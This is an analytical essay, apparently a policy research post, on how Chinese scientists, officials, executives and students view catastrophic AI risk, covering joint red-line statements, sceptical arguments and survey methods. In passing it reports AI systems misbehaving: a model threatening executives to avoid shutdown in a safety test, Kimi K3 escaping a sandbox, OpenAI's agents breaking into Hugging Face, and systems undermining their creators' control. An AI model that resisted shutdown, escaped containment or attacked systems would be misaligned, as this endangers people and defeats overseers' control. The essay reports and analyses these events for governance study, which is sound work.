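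Xue, Fu and Zeng put more weight on politics. Xue led the drafting of a July 2024 report recommending that governments fund and share the products of safety research, such as risk assessment tools, as public goods. He also cares about countries with little AI of their own. At one forum, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, he presented a draft index of national AI capacity, and speakers stressed the needs of developing countries. Fu, whose centre has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks, argued in a February 2025 newspaper article that cooperation on safety must rise above geopolitics. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and he has endorsed the AI Red Lines call for global limits.

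These positions are fairly comfortable to hold in Beijing, because more safety research need not slow anyone down and an appeal for cooperation puts at least half the burden on Washington. Huang's pause would have required more, though in 2023 it would mainly have stopped American companies, because few Chinese labs were near the threshold.

### What the joint texts demand

These experts have signed much stronger warnings with foreign scientists. In October 2023 Yao and Xue joined Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, as co-authors of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which *Science* published the following May. They warned of "large-scale loss of life" and of the marginalization or extinction of humanity, and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

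At the end of that month, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford. At these meetings, senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on a joint statement, which they then present to governments. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy, signed the first one. It was short and general, and called for the world to coordinate research and governance to keep uncontrolled AI development from putting humanity at unacceptable risk.

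The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories, who included Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Huang and Zhang Ya-Qin, proposed five limits:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
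- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- None should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The enforcement plan is more demanding than the list. Governments would immediately start registering models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and would have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. Developers would have to prove that their models would not cross the lines. A country could sell AI on world markets only if an international audit found its rules adequate. The signatories also extended the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety to cover government funders, which in China would mean the state itself.

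Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, also signed, as did the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The next day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the organizers had an interest in describing the meeting favorably, and the officials promised nothing in public.

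In Venice that September, the group considered what governments should do if the red lines failed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for each state to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and for these authorities to write a joint emergency plan. Developers of models above certain capability levels would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe, and independent auditors would check it. Governments and philanthropists would fund research into how states could verify each other's claims about their AI. In the longer term, an international regime would prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

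The title of the Venice statement is close to that of Xue's report, which appeared two months earlier, and Xue signed both. The phrase may have spread from China to the West, although much Chinese concern about AI did come from the West, as people often say.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, just before WAIC. Earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, but this time the signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. They also wanted red lines that an international body could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

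Yao signed all four statements. According to the signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, two CAICT employees and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun signed in Shanghai. The CAICT signatures are arguably the most interesting, because CAICT is part of the industry ministry's system. Zhou took part in the Shanghai meeting, which his lab helped host, but he is not on the list, though two of his researchers are. Gao is not on any of the four lists. The organizers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

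In 2026 several of the same people worked through Chinese-led bodies. In March Zeng chaired a discussion among more than 50 experts about a planned report on understanding and governing the risks of frontier AI. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference (2026) is sponsoring the report, and Xue attended the discussion as an adviser. At WAIC in July, Zhou and Xue spoke at a forum that covered open-weight models, recursive self-improvement and global governance, according to Concordia AI. Guests on the Sinica Podcast (2026) that month said the Chinese safety community was shifting its attention from bias and deepfakes towards weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

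### Whether the warnings cost anything

Chinese experts do discuss the risks of AI, although Thomas Mahnken, who heads an American defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about them. A more serious objection is that academics give up nothing by signing a letter about extinction, and gain the company of Nobel laureates and invitations to Venice. Logogram thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts speak up largely to join this global group of far-sighted scientists, and is most suspicious of those who came to the subject recently and have little of substance to say.

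The usual reply points to the scientists' talks to Chinese audiences. Logogram adds that these talks are among the most prominent and authoritative views that Chinese readers with a moderate interest in AI will come across, so they shape the public opinion that the Party then has to deal with. But an influential talk in Beijing can still carry little risk for a professor while the leadership has no settled view, and it can also raise the professor's standing. Some of the best-known "domestic" remarks, including Yao's about elimination, were made at WAIC, which many foreign guests attend.

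The dates are better evidence, because Fu led work on a set of principles for safe and controllable AI in 2019, Yao was raising the subject by about 2020, and Gao and Huang published their paper in 2021, all before ChatGPT made such worries fashionable. Huang's interest goes back to 2015, although he was more hopeful then. He wrote that a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity might merge with it, but admitted it remained to be seen "whether we’ll encounter angels or devils".

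Another test is what people do with the resources they control, and the two lab heads differ on it. Zhou's lab pays for one of the largest and best programmes of safety research in China, although by Logogram's standard he should be under suspicion. He came to the subject late, and his 45-degree graph looks rather like one that METR, an American evaluation group, had published shortly before. Huang has thought about advanced AI for over a decade and has asked for much more spending on its risks, but the Beijing Academy has not produced much safety research.

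Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, think the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a role in international discussions. If so, the experts' worry is little evidence that the leadership shares it, and officials may value the experts because foreigners find them convincing.

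In March 2024 Zhipu's chief executive signed on to a red line against AI that improves itself without human approval. By November 2026 the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. That need not break the promise, since Zhipu's engineers would presumably approve each step, but signing does not seem to have made the company more reluctant to pursue self-improving AI.

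## Chinese officials, executives and scholars who doubt the danger or put development first

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Mint. He also promised staff "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how models reach their decisions.

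Like Tang, most Chinese opponents of a slowdown do not call advanced AI harmless. Some think falling behind would be more dangerous, some that the worst risks are still distant for Chinese labs, and some that American companies are exploiting fear of AI. Other critics think AI is overhyped, but that is a doubt about its benefits and has little to do with catastrophe.

### Falling behind as the greater danger

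According to a Party saying, failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. This became easier to believe in 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that automatically finds security flaws in software. Its owner can use it to repair its own systems or break into other people's. Chinese officials were alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, named it as a risk to China's critical infrastructure.

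In June the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two of its advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide, as Wang and Zhang (2026) wrote in the *China Daily* article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*. Any foreign company that relied on those models for its defences lost access to them.

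Hugging Face had a related problem in July, when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. American models were too restricted to be much help, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In that case, access to a capable Chinese model slightly improved safety.

These episodes give China good reason to want strong models of its own, but not to refuse limits on those models, because a model that helps defenders find flaws also helps attackers find them, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

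The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same argument on 8 September 2026: "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes the remark in a call for serious talks with Beijing on the pace of AI development. If each government treats the other's refusal to pause as proof that it must race, both will race even if both would prefer not to.

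Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described the same trap for an individual engineer. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make AI calculations run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. In a blog post that went viral in September, he reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training runs, other companies' models would end his career anyway. He concluded that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated by Irene Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026).

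Those who warn of the danger reply that winning the race would not protect the winner. In Shanghai in 2025, Zheng Nanning called the advantage from rushing temporary. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the *Global Times* that a winner-takes-all approach could leave the major powers without basic coordination and safeguards (Chen Qingrui, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Xin was criticizing the United States, but the point applies to China as well. Cai (2026), also of Fudan, accepts in *Shared safety responsibility* that the Americans are ahead in several fields but still calls guardrails a duty of both countries.

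Beijing has not always put development first. In 2023 Chinese companies were well behind ChatGPT, yet they delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, which largely concerned content. Officials will evidently slow development to address some dangers, but loss of control is not yet clearly one of them.

### A danger that American labs meet first

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave the clearest version of this argument on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay. He told reporters that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may therefore see risks that Chinese developers cannot. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* quotes him as saying that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they feel those risks too.

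Xu also wanted to balance development and risk management. But a Chinese report of the same remarks, etnet's *【ＡＩ】華為：中國AI開發水平暫未面臨美企所指安全風險階段* (2026) ("Huawei: China's AI has not yet reached the stage of the safety risks US companies describe"), describes a stricter sequence, in which Chinese developers can advance the technology and control its risks together only after they have felt the risks themselves.

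This argument has some merit. Researchers cannot study a behaviour that their models are too weak to show, and rules written for an imagined system may miss what goes wrong in a real one. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab is quoted in Mint as saying that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster. CAICT's view that loss of control is a medium-to-low priority rests on a similar judgement about timing.

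Huawei is China's main supplier of hardware for training advanced AI, so it profits when Chinese labs speed up. This probably doesn't fully explain Xu's view, because he said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment for its existing customers.

A bigger problem is that Chinese models have begun to bypass sandboxes, the isolated environments used to test software. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed one at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. CNA reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside. Zhipu had said in August that it had matched Mythos. If so, at least one Chinese company already had the ability that had alarmed Beijing a few months earlier.

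Huawei's own forecasts also make the danger seem less remote. That same week the company predicted up to 900 billion active AI agents by 2035, about a hundred for every person then alive, and called agent security a crucial technology.

Chinese developers may also perceive fewer risks because they test less for dangerous behaviour, which makes them less likely to find it however capable their models are. Qian added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of assessing effects on society as Americans do, and Kimi K3 escaped from a British test, not a Chinese one.

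Xu's advice would suit a hazard that begins small and gives developers time to react. But if capabilities jump, a company that waits to feel the risk before controlling it would act too late. The CAC's standards committee warned in the 2025 Framework of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", after which a system might acquire resources and copy itself.

### Warnings as an American strategy

In his essay, Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he wanted the United States to widen its lead before negotiating, and to negotiate on conditions. Besides the restrictions on chips and distillation, he asked for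 better protection against the theft of model weights. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call to slow down.

The *Global Times* replied the next day, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September a *China Daily* editorial called the three executives' appeal a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors keen on American AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes these three aims in full. The editorial compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

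The two newspapers have a strong case against the plan itself. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while keeping their lead over China. No Chinese government could treat that as a neutral safety measure, since China would stay behind however safe its models became. The remark about investors was also fair, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

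But neither newspaper denied the danger. The *Global Times* commentary acknowledged that rapid progress had brought a risk of losing control of AI, and called it a problem for all humanity. It argued that excluding China would make the risk worse, according to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本* ("Anthropic calls for slower AI; *Global Times*: America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). The *China Daily* editorial ended by asking the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

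On the day of that editorial, TC260 published version 3.0 of the Framework, which describes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement". The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* points out that Amodei gave the same process as a reason for caution. China's own standards committee shares this concern, which suggests that talk of self-improving AI is more than an American ploy.

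The theory of a concerted American strategy also fits poorly with American politics, since President Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax" and Vice-President JD Vance called demands for regulation a "Trojan horse" that would help the AI giants block their competitors. Vance's suspicion is almost the same as the editorial's, except that he sees smaller American companies as the victims. Zhou Shuchun's China Daily column *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), published the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet, contains both remarks.

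Zhou concedes that fears of losing control are "not entirely unfounded". He even takes the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that models are learning to improve themselves. That is an odd inference, because the agents attacked another company's systems and did not make themselves more intelligent. A newspaper that thought the danger was invented would be unlikely to publish a reading more alarming than the facts support.

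Many Chinese readers distrust the people who warn about AI more than the warnings themselves. Irene Zhang says that political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and polls to explain American motives, and so tend to miss sincere conviction. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei supports export controls because he wants democracies to stay ahead in a technology that could multiply national power. The man was baffled that this was the whole explanation.

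Chinese engineers are angrier, because they had thought of the Americans as colleagues. Liu's blog post compared Anthropic having sole control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Outlets including the state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked him to remove it.

Liu believes AI is powerful, and he fears that a few companies will own the best systems while everyone else makes do with weak ones. He worries about Anthropic holding that power much as Amodei worries about the Communist Party holding it if China takes the lead. Liu wants to give everyone cheap, open models, which would spread the power but also make misuse easier.

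An earlier essay by Amodei, "The Adolescence of Technology", had a smoother reception. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a translation that omitted only the paragraph calling the Party a threat and kept the general discussion of misuse by authoritarian governments. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* attributes such cuts mostly to individual contributors and editors, not to state orders. An editor could remove the accusation from the earlier essay and keep its warning, but the September plan would have made little sense without its provisions on China.

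In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025) of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy asks why governments that agree about a shared danger go straight back to competing. People can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon or the warming of the climate, Dong argues, but nobody can prove whether the greatest risk from AI is mass unemployment, a machine takeover or something else. Whoever defines the risk therefore gains power over the rules.

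Dong argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an indispensable partner in controlling it, and that Europe prefers to discuss ethics because it is good at regulation. Unlike the editorials, Dong applies the same analysis to China, arguing that its description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong adds that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however anyone defines the risks.

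Dong explains well why scientists' warnings have not become agreements between governments. But the risks were easier to observe by late 2026 than when the essay appeared. A sandbox escape is a specific event, and Wang Lihong and the American labs describe it in much the same terms. Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on particular dangers in the red lines they signed in 2024. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over framing and priorities.

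Dong proposes letting different systems of governance compete and learn from one another. This makes sense for problems such as bias or unemployment, where a country's bad rules mostly harm that country, but much less sense for a model that can copy itself abroad or help start a pandemic, because one country's failed experiment could then harm all the others.

### The foreign ministry's two answers

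The foreign ministry seemed to change its position overnight. On 14 September a reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's English-language report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

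The next day Bloomberg asked him to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. This time Guo said that AI's incredible speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

Guo's two answers differ less in Chinese. On the first day he objected to "spreading various threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事), according to Xinhua's Chinese report. The phrase could cover stories about China as a threat as well as stories about AI, though Xinhua took him to mean AI in its headline. On the second day, in the text the *Beijing Daily* printed, he spoke of measures for "preventing loss of control" (防范失控). The same phrase appears among the principles of the 2025 Framework, so he was repeating existing policy.

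Guo's two answers differ mostly because he was first responding to an accusation against China and then to a question about the technology. A government that thinks AI is dangerous but resents the blame could give both answers. On the second day he also rejected the American executives' plan, though not their reason for it, saying that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should play the main role.

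His second answer still committed China to very little. He promised to prevent misuse in general but did not say how likely an AI-assisted biological weapon was, and he took no position on whether Chinese labs should slow down. According to China Review News, he added on 28 September that China was willing to use the new government dialogue on AI that it had agreed on with the United States at that month's summit.

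### AI as an overhyped investment

In November 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, published Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, a survey of Chinese skeptics, most of whom doubt that AI is as useful as its promoters claim. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said that year that people overhyped large models and that there was still a "significant gap" before they could serve as production tools. Mei Hong of Peking University complained that enthusiasts generalize from isolated successes and promise too much.

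Some economists question how much AI raises productivity. Wu Xiaoying, also of Peking University, compares AI to the Solow paradox, named after the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Tencent Research Institute, part of one of China's largest internet companies, has likewise argued that much of AI's contribution to growth came from investment in AI rather than higher productivity.

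Other critics think China is wasting money on duplicated AI projects. Local leaders do not want to miss the boom, and the Party secretary of Guangxi, which matters little in AI, declared that it "cannot be absent". Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that such duplication would leave overcapacity and bad debts. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province should be building AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In 2023 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called the repeated development of basic models a "tremendous waste of social resources", though Baidu already had such a model and would have gained from fewer rivals.

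Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, calls the field chaotic beneath its exciting surface and thinks the fuss over large models has pushed basic research aside. A person can hold such views and still fear a catastrophe. Daniel Fu also counts Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi among the sceptics, although they worry that AI will become too capable. As an example, Yao cited a safety test in which a model sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down.

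The two kinds of doubt also call for different policies. To stop the waste, Beijing would tell most provinces to stay out of AI. This would do nothing about a dangerous model at a leading lab, and could send that lab more money and chips.

Doubts about AI's usefulness have some bearing on the risk of catastrophe, because a technology that cannot do ordinary work seems unlikely to escape human control. That view was more reasonable when Sun spoke in 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework, and Chinese officials had pressed their companies to match Mythos because they believed it worked. The economists could still be right about productivity, since an AI system could break into a power company's network well before it made the economy noticeably richer.

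## What surveys and collected statements show about the split

Quotations from people in China who warn of an AI catastrophe, and from people who doubt it, are easy to find, but they don't show how many people hold each view. The Economist, in *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024), reported that "China's elite is split over artificial intelligence". (A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) The article begins with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who warned Xi about catastrophic risks from AI on his last trip to Beijing in July 2023. American technology bosses and former officials later discussed the subject in private with Chinese counterparts. The Chinese who attend such meetings are probably more worried about catastrophe than their colleagues, and foreigners are more likely to hear from them.

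Two years later Lee drew the line between control and speed instead. Lee puts the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the state planning agency and the industry ministry on the side of speed. The latter two help carry out a government plan to push the adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 90% by 2030. Lee admits that the two sides overlap, since the industry ministry co-issued the rules on labelling AI content. Neither side is made up of people who mainly fear losing control of frontier AI. Lee also finds little sign in the army's public doctrine that officers want restraint.

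The size of the cautious camp depends on which question is asked. The state security minister is on the cautious side of Lee's line, although he worries most about political rumours. Nobody seems to have published a count of either camp or a poll of Chinese officials about AI, and the best-known survey covers students.

### A thousand students in April 2024

For *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through each university's Treehole, an online platform that only current students can use, and paid each participant a random sum of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). Students gave a WeChat ID to collect the money, which also stopped anyone from answering twice on one account. Students chose whether to take part,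 so the sample was not random.

The American figures below come from polls held in 2022 and 2023, some with different wording.

| Question | Students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| Should the world pause large-scale AI for at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | 51–61% yes, 19–25% no |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | 55–82% yes |
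| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no | 44% thought extinction from AI very or somewhat likely |
| Will AI one day be more intelligent than people? | 50% yes, 33% no | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Do you worry about AI's effects on your life? | 31% worried, 49% little or not at all | 72% little or not at all |

(The article's own summary misprints the result on regulation as 31%.)

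The students were clearly more hopeful than Americans about AI's effect on society, and fewer of them feared extinction. They also ranked misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question, so the students' ranking is weak evidence of a distinctly Chinese view. The students worried more than Americans about AI in their own lives, contrary to the usual account of Chinese people as carefree optimists about AI.

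The best evidence of a split comes from another question, about which AI risks worried the students most. Surveillance and loss of privacy got the most first-place votes (27%), and existential risk came second. When Corvino and Li combined all the rankings, misinformation overtook existential risk. This suggests that a minority of students ranked existential risk first while many others ranked it far lower.

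Two of the questions are hard to interpret. 60.7% of students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and Corvino and Li conclude that most think safety requires cooperation. But a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed. On the threat to the human race, students were asked how worried they were, but the article reports how many agreed that the threat was possible, and a person can think a threat is possible without worrying about it.

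Many of these students will have influential careers, but few will run a ministry before the 2040s, and their elders may think differently. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than those at Peking University and were less likely to believe it would surpass human intelligence. Yet several of the best-known Chinese scholars who warn about advanced AI teach at Tsinghua. The answers are from 2024, before the plenum and long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they are a poor guide even to what students think now.

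### Later polls of the public and researchers

International surveys often leave China out. Pew Research Center interviewed 45,658 people in 37 countries in the first half of 2026, but no one in mainland China. In surveys that do include China, respondents there have repeatedly been enthusiastic about AI. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026).

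People who give such answers may still fear catastrophe, since someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster could still expect more good than harm. The answers may also reflect a fear of missing out on AI rather than enthusiasm for it. In Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, Zilan Qian traces Chinese attitudes back to the 1990s, when state companies laid off more than 24 million workers while the southern coast grew rich. People learned to treat each new trend as the last bus to prosperity, first English, then coding and now AI. Qian argues that most polls cannot separate this anxiety from excitement. In one set of results, 95% were willing to accept AI although 49% expected it to replace jobs.

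In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in China more directly about AI's dangers, as part of a nine-country survey that *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes. On a seven-point scale, the Chinese respondents averaged 5.24 for four statements about AI's benefits and 4.56 for four about its risks, so they leaned towards agreeing with both. The risks were mass unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity. The average doesn't show how people answered the item on existential threats, and the item on voters probably seemed odd to people in a one-party state.

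People who fear AI may not support restraint. Across the nine countries in the same survey, people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let the military use it, and Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard it as a strategic necessity. Chinese officials who were alarmed by Mythos and then pushed companies to match it seem to have reasoned similarly.

There is less evidence on Chinese researchers. Corvino and Li report that 76% of the students and scholars in AI-related fields surveyed by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term AI thought "strong AI", a loose term for AI at or above human level, was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050. In another of the centre's polls, about 27% of respondents supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Support was much higher, at 91%, for a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large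 models used in social services, but that question mentioned no drawbacks.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of AI researchers, with 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% wrote about existential risk. Of those who gave a country, 8% worked in China, roughly 300 people, but the paper does not report their answers separately. The questionnaire was only in English, and fewer than one in twelve recipients completed it.

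The wording of the questions also affects these results. O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably criticize an earlier survey for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction, because this treats them as if they could know it and hides their uncertainty. But O'Donovan and colleagues' own question can understate concern about extinction, since someone who thinks extinction fairly likely but worries even more about fraud would not be counted in the 3%.

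Expert panels have even fewer Chinese members. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists from around the world, only 17 of them from Asia.

### Collections of statements

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (July 2024), Wasil and Durgin tried to compare US and Chinese leaders through their public statements. For the Chinese half, they searched for 通用人工智能 (AGI) and used the results to find further terms, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They chose statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to AI safety and security, giving priority to officials and to academics at leading institutions that advise the government. Durgin translated the statements that had no English version.

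They concluded that experts in both countries worry about intelligence explosions and systems that escape control, but wrote that their search was not systematic and did not aim to describe the debate over how likely these risks are. Experts who discussed the risks only to dismiss them would not qualify for the list, nor would those who never mentioned them, so the list gives little indication of what share of Chinese experts are worried.

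The list is also short. Of its seven Chinese quotations on safety and security, three come from a single TC260 document, and two of those three are about banned or "unhealthy" content, not extreme risk. The Chinese half quotes four scholars by name, and the references for all four lead to the same website, Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety, which means much of the selection had happened before Wasil and Durgin began.

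The collection still shows that particular people held a view by a particular date, and one quotation is enough to refute the claim that nobody in China discusses these dangers. For example, Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity expert at Guangzhou University, warned in 2020 that machines willing to harm people to defend their own "right to survive" would bring disaster.

Later collections have the same limits. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, and its title shows that the institute was looking for encouraging signs. Fu looked for sceptics and found many. Zeng Yi is in both Fu's survey and Wasil and Durgin's list, so adding the two together to measure the camps would count him twice.

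Chan makes the opposite generalization, that China "doesn’t fret as much about AI as an existential threat to humanity". He points out that its political leaders and AI founders do not warn of such a threat and that the idea is not central to Chinese policy. He is probably right when comparing China with Silicon Valley, but silence is weak evidence of what people think where speaking out can be risky.

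### Censorship and translation

Censorship could distort the polls in either direction. Corvino and Li worried that students would give safe answers, and the strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches the government's position. The WeChat IDs may have made some students more careful. But a student who wanted only to please the authorities would be unlikely to have chosen surveillance as the greatest danger. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Survey*, one of the two researchers recalled that the students they met were "incredibly casual" about it and mostly amused, because private surveys are so rare in China.

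Published statements are probably more distorted than anonymous answers, and the distortion is probably greater for some fears than for others. The New York Times reports that censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. Warnings about superintelligence, by contrast, have appeared in *Qiushi*. A foreigner who collects Chinese statements may therefore find too few complaints about everyday harms and overestimate how much Chinese critics care about extinction.

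Translation adds further errors. Corvino and Li wanted to ask about "transformative AI", which usually means AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but they had to use the Chinese term for "frontier AI", which could just mean the best current chatbots. The phrase 智能爆发 in the November *Qiushi* article becomes "intelligence explosion" in English, but some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, according to jacquesthibs. The article warns about human survival either way, but English readers may see a reference to a specific theory that some Chinese readers missed.

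### What an informative survey would look like

A good survey would sample at random from a list of the people who matter. The list might include TC260's working groups, the testers at CAICT, mid-level officials at the CAC and the industry ministry, and senior engineers at the main labs. Researchers would report results and refusals separately for each group. A single average would mean little, because a professor's answer would count as much as that of an official who can block a model's release.

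The questions would describe events and avoid the word *anquan*. One might ask how likely it is that, within ten years, an AI system will copy itself to outside servers and resist every attempt to shut it down for a week. Others would ask about trade-offs, such as whether the respondent would delay a Chinese model by six months if it could help to make a biological weapon, and whether the answer would change if American companies refused to delay theirs. Someone who fears the danger but puts catching up first might well agree to the delay and then change their answer if American companies refused, while someone who sees no danger would reject the delay from the start.

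*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on which ideas they knew and which objections they held, and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Asking similar questions in China would show whether sceptics there have rejected the arguments or never come across them. It could also test jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

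Repeating the survey would show whether opinion is changing. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, although such studies of political elites are rare even in the United States. A Chinese survey before and after the Hugging Face break-in would have been more useful than most of the commentary on it.

For sensitive questions, researchers can use a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China is developing AI too fast". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the average is 1.5 in the first group and 1.8 in the second, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, and in most cases nobody can tell which respondents do. The method needs hundreds of respondents, and recruiting that many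 officials would be difficult.

Outsiders are unlikely to get that kind of access. They could instead go through every WAIC keynote since 2022 and record whether the speaker warned of catastrophe, dismissed the risk or did not mention it. That would still measure only public statements, but it would include the speakers whom Wasil and Durgin's method leaves out.

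## The Third Plenum clause and its translations

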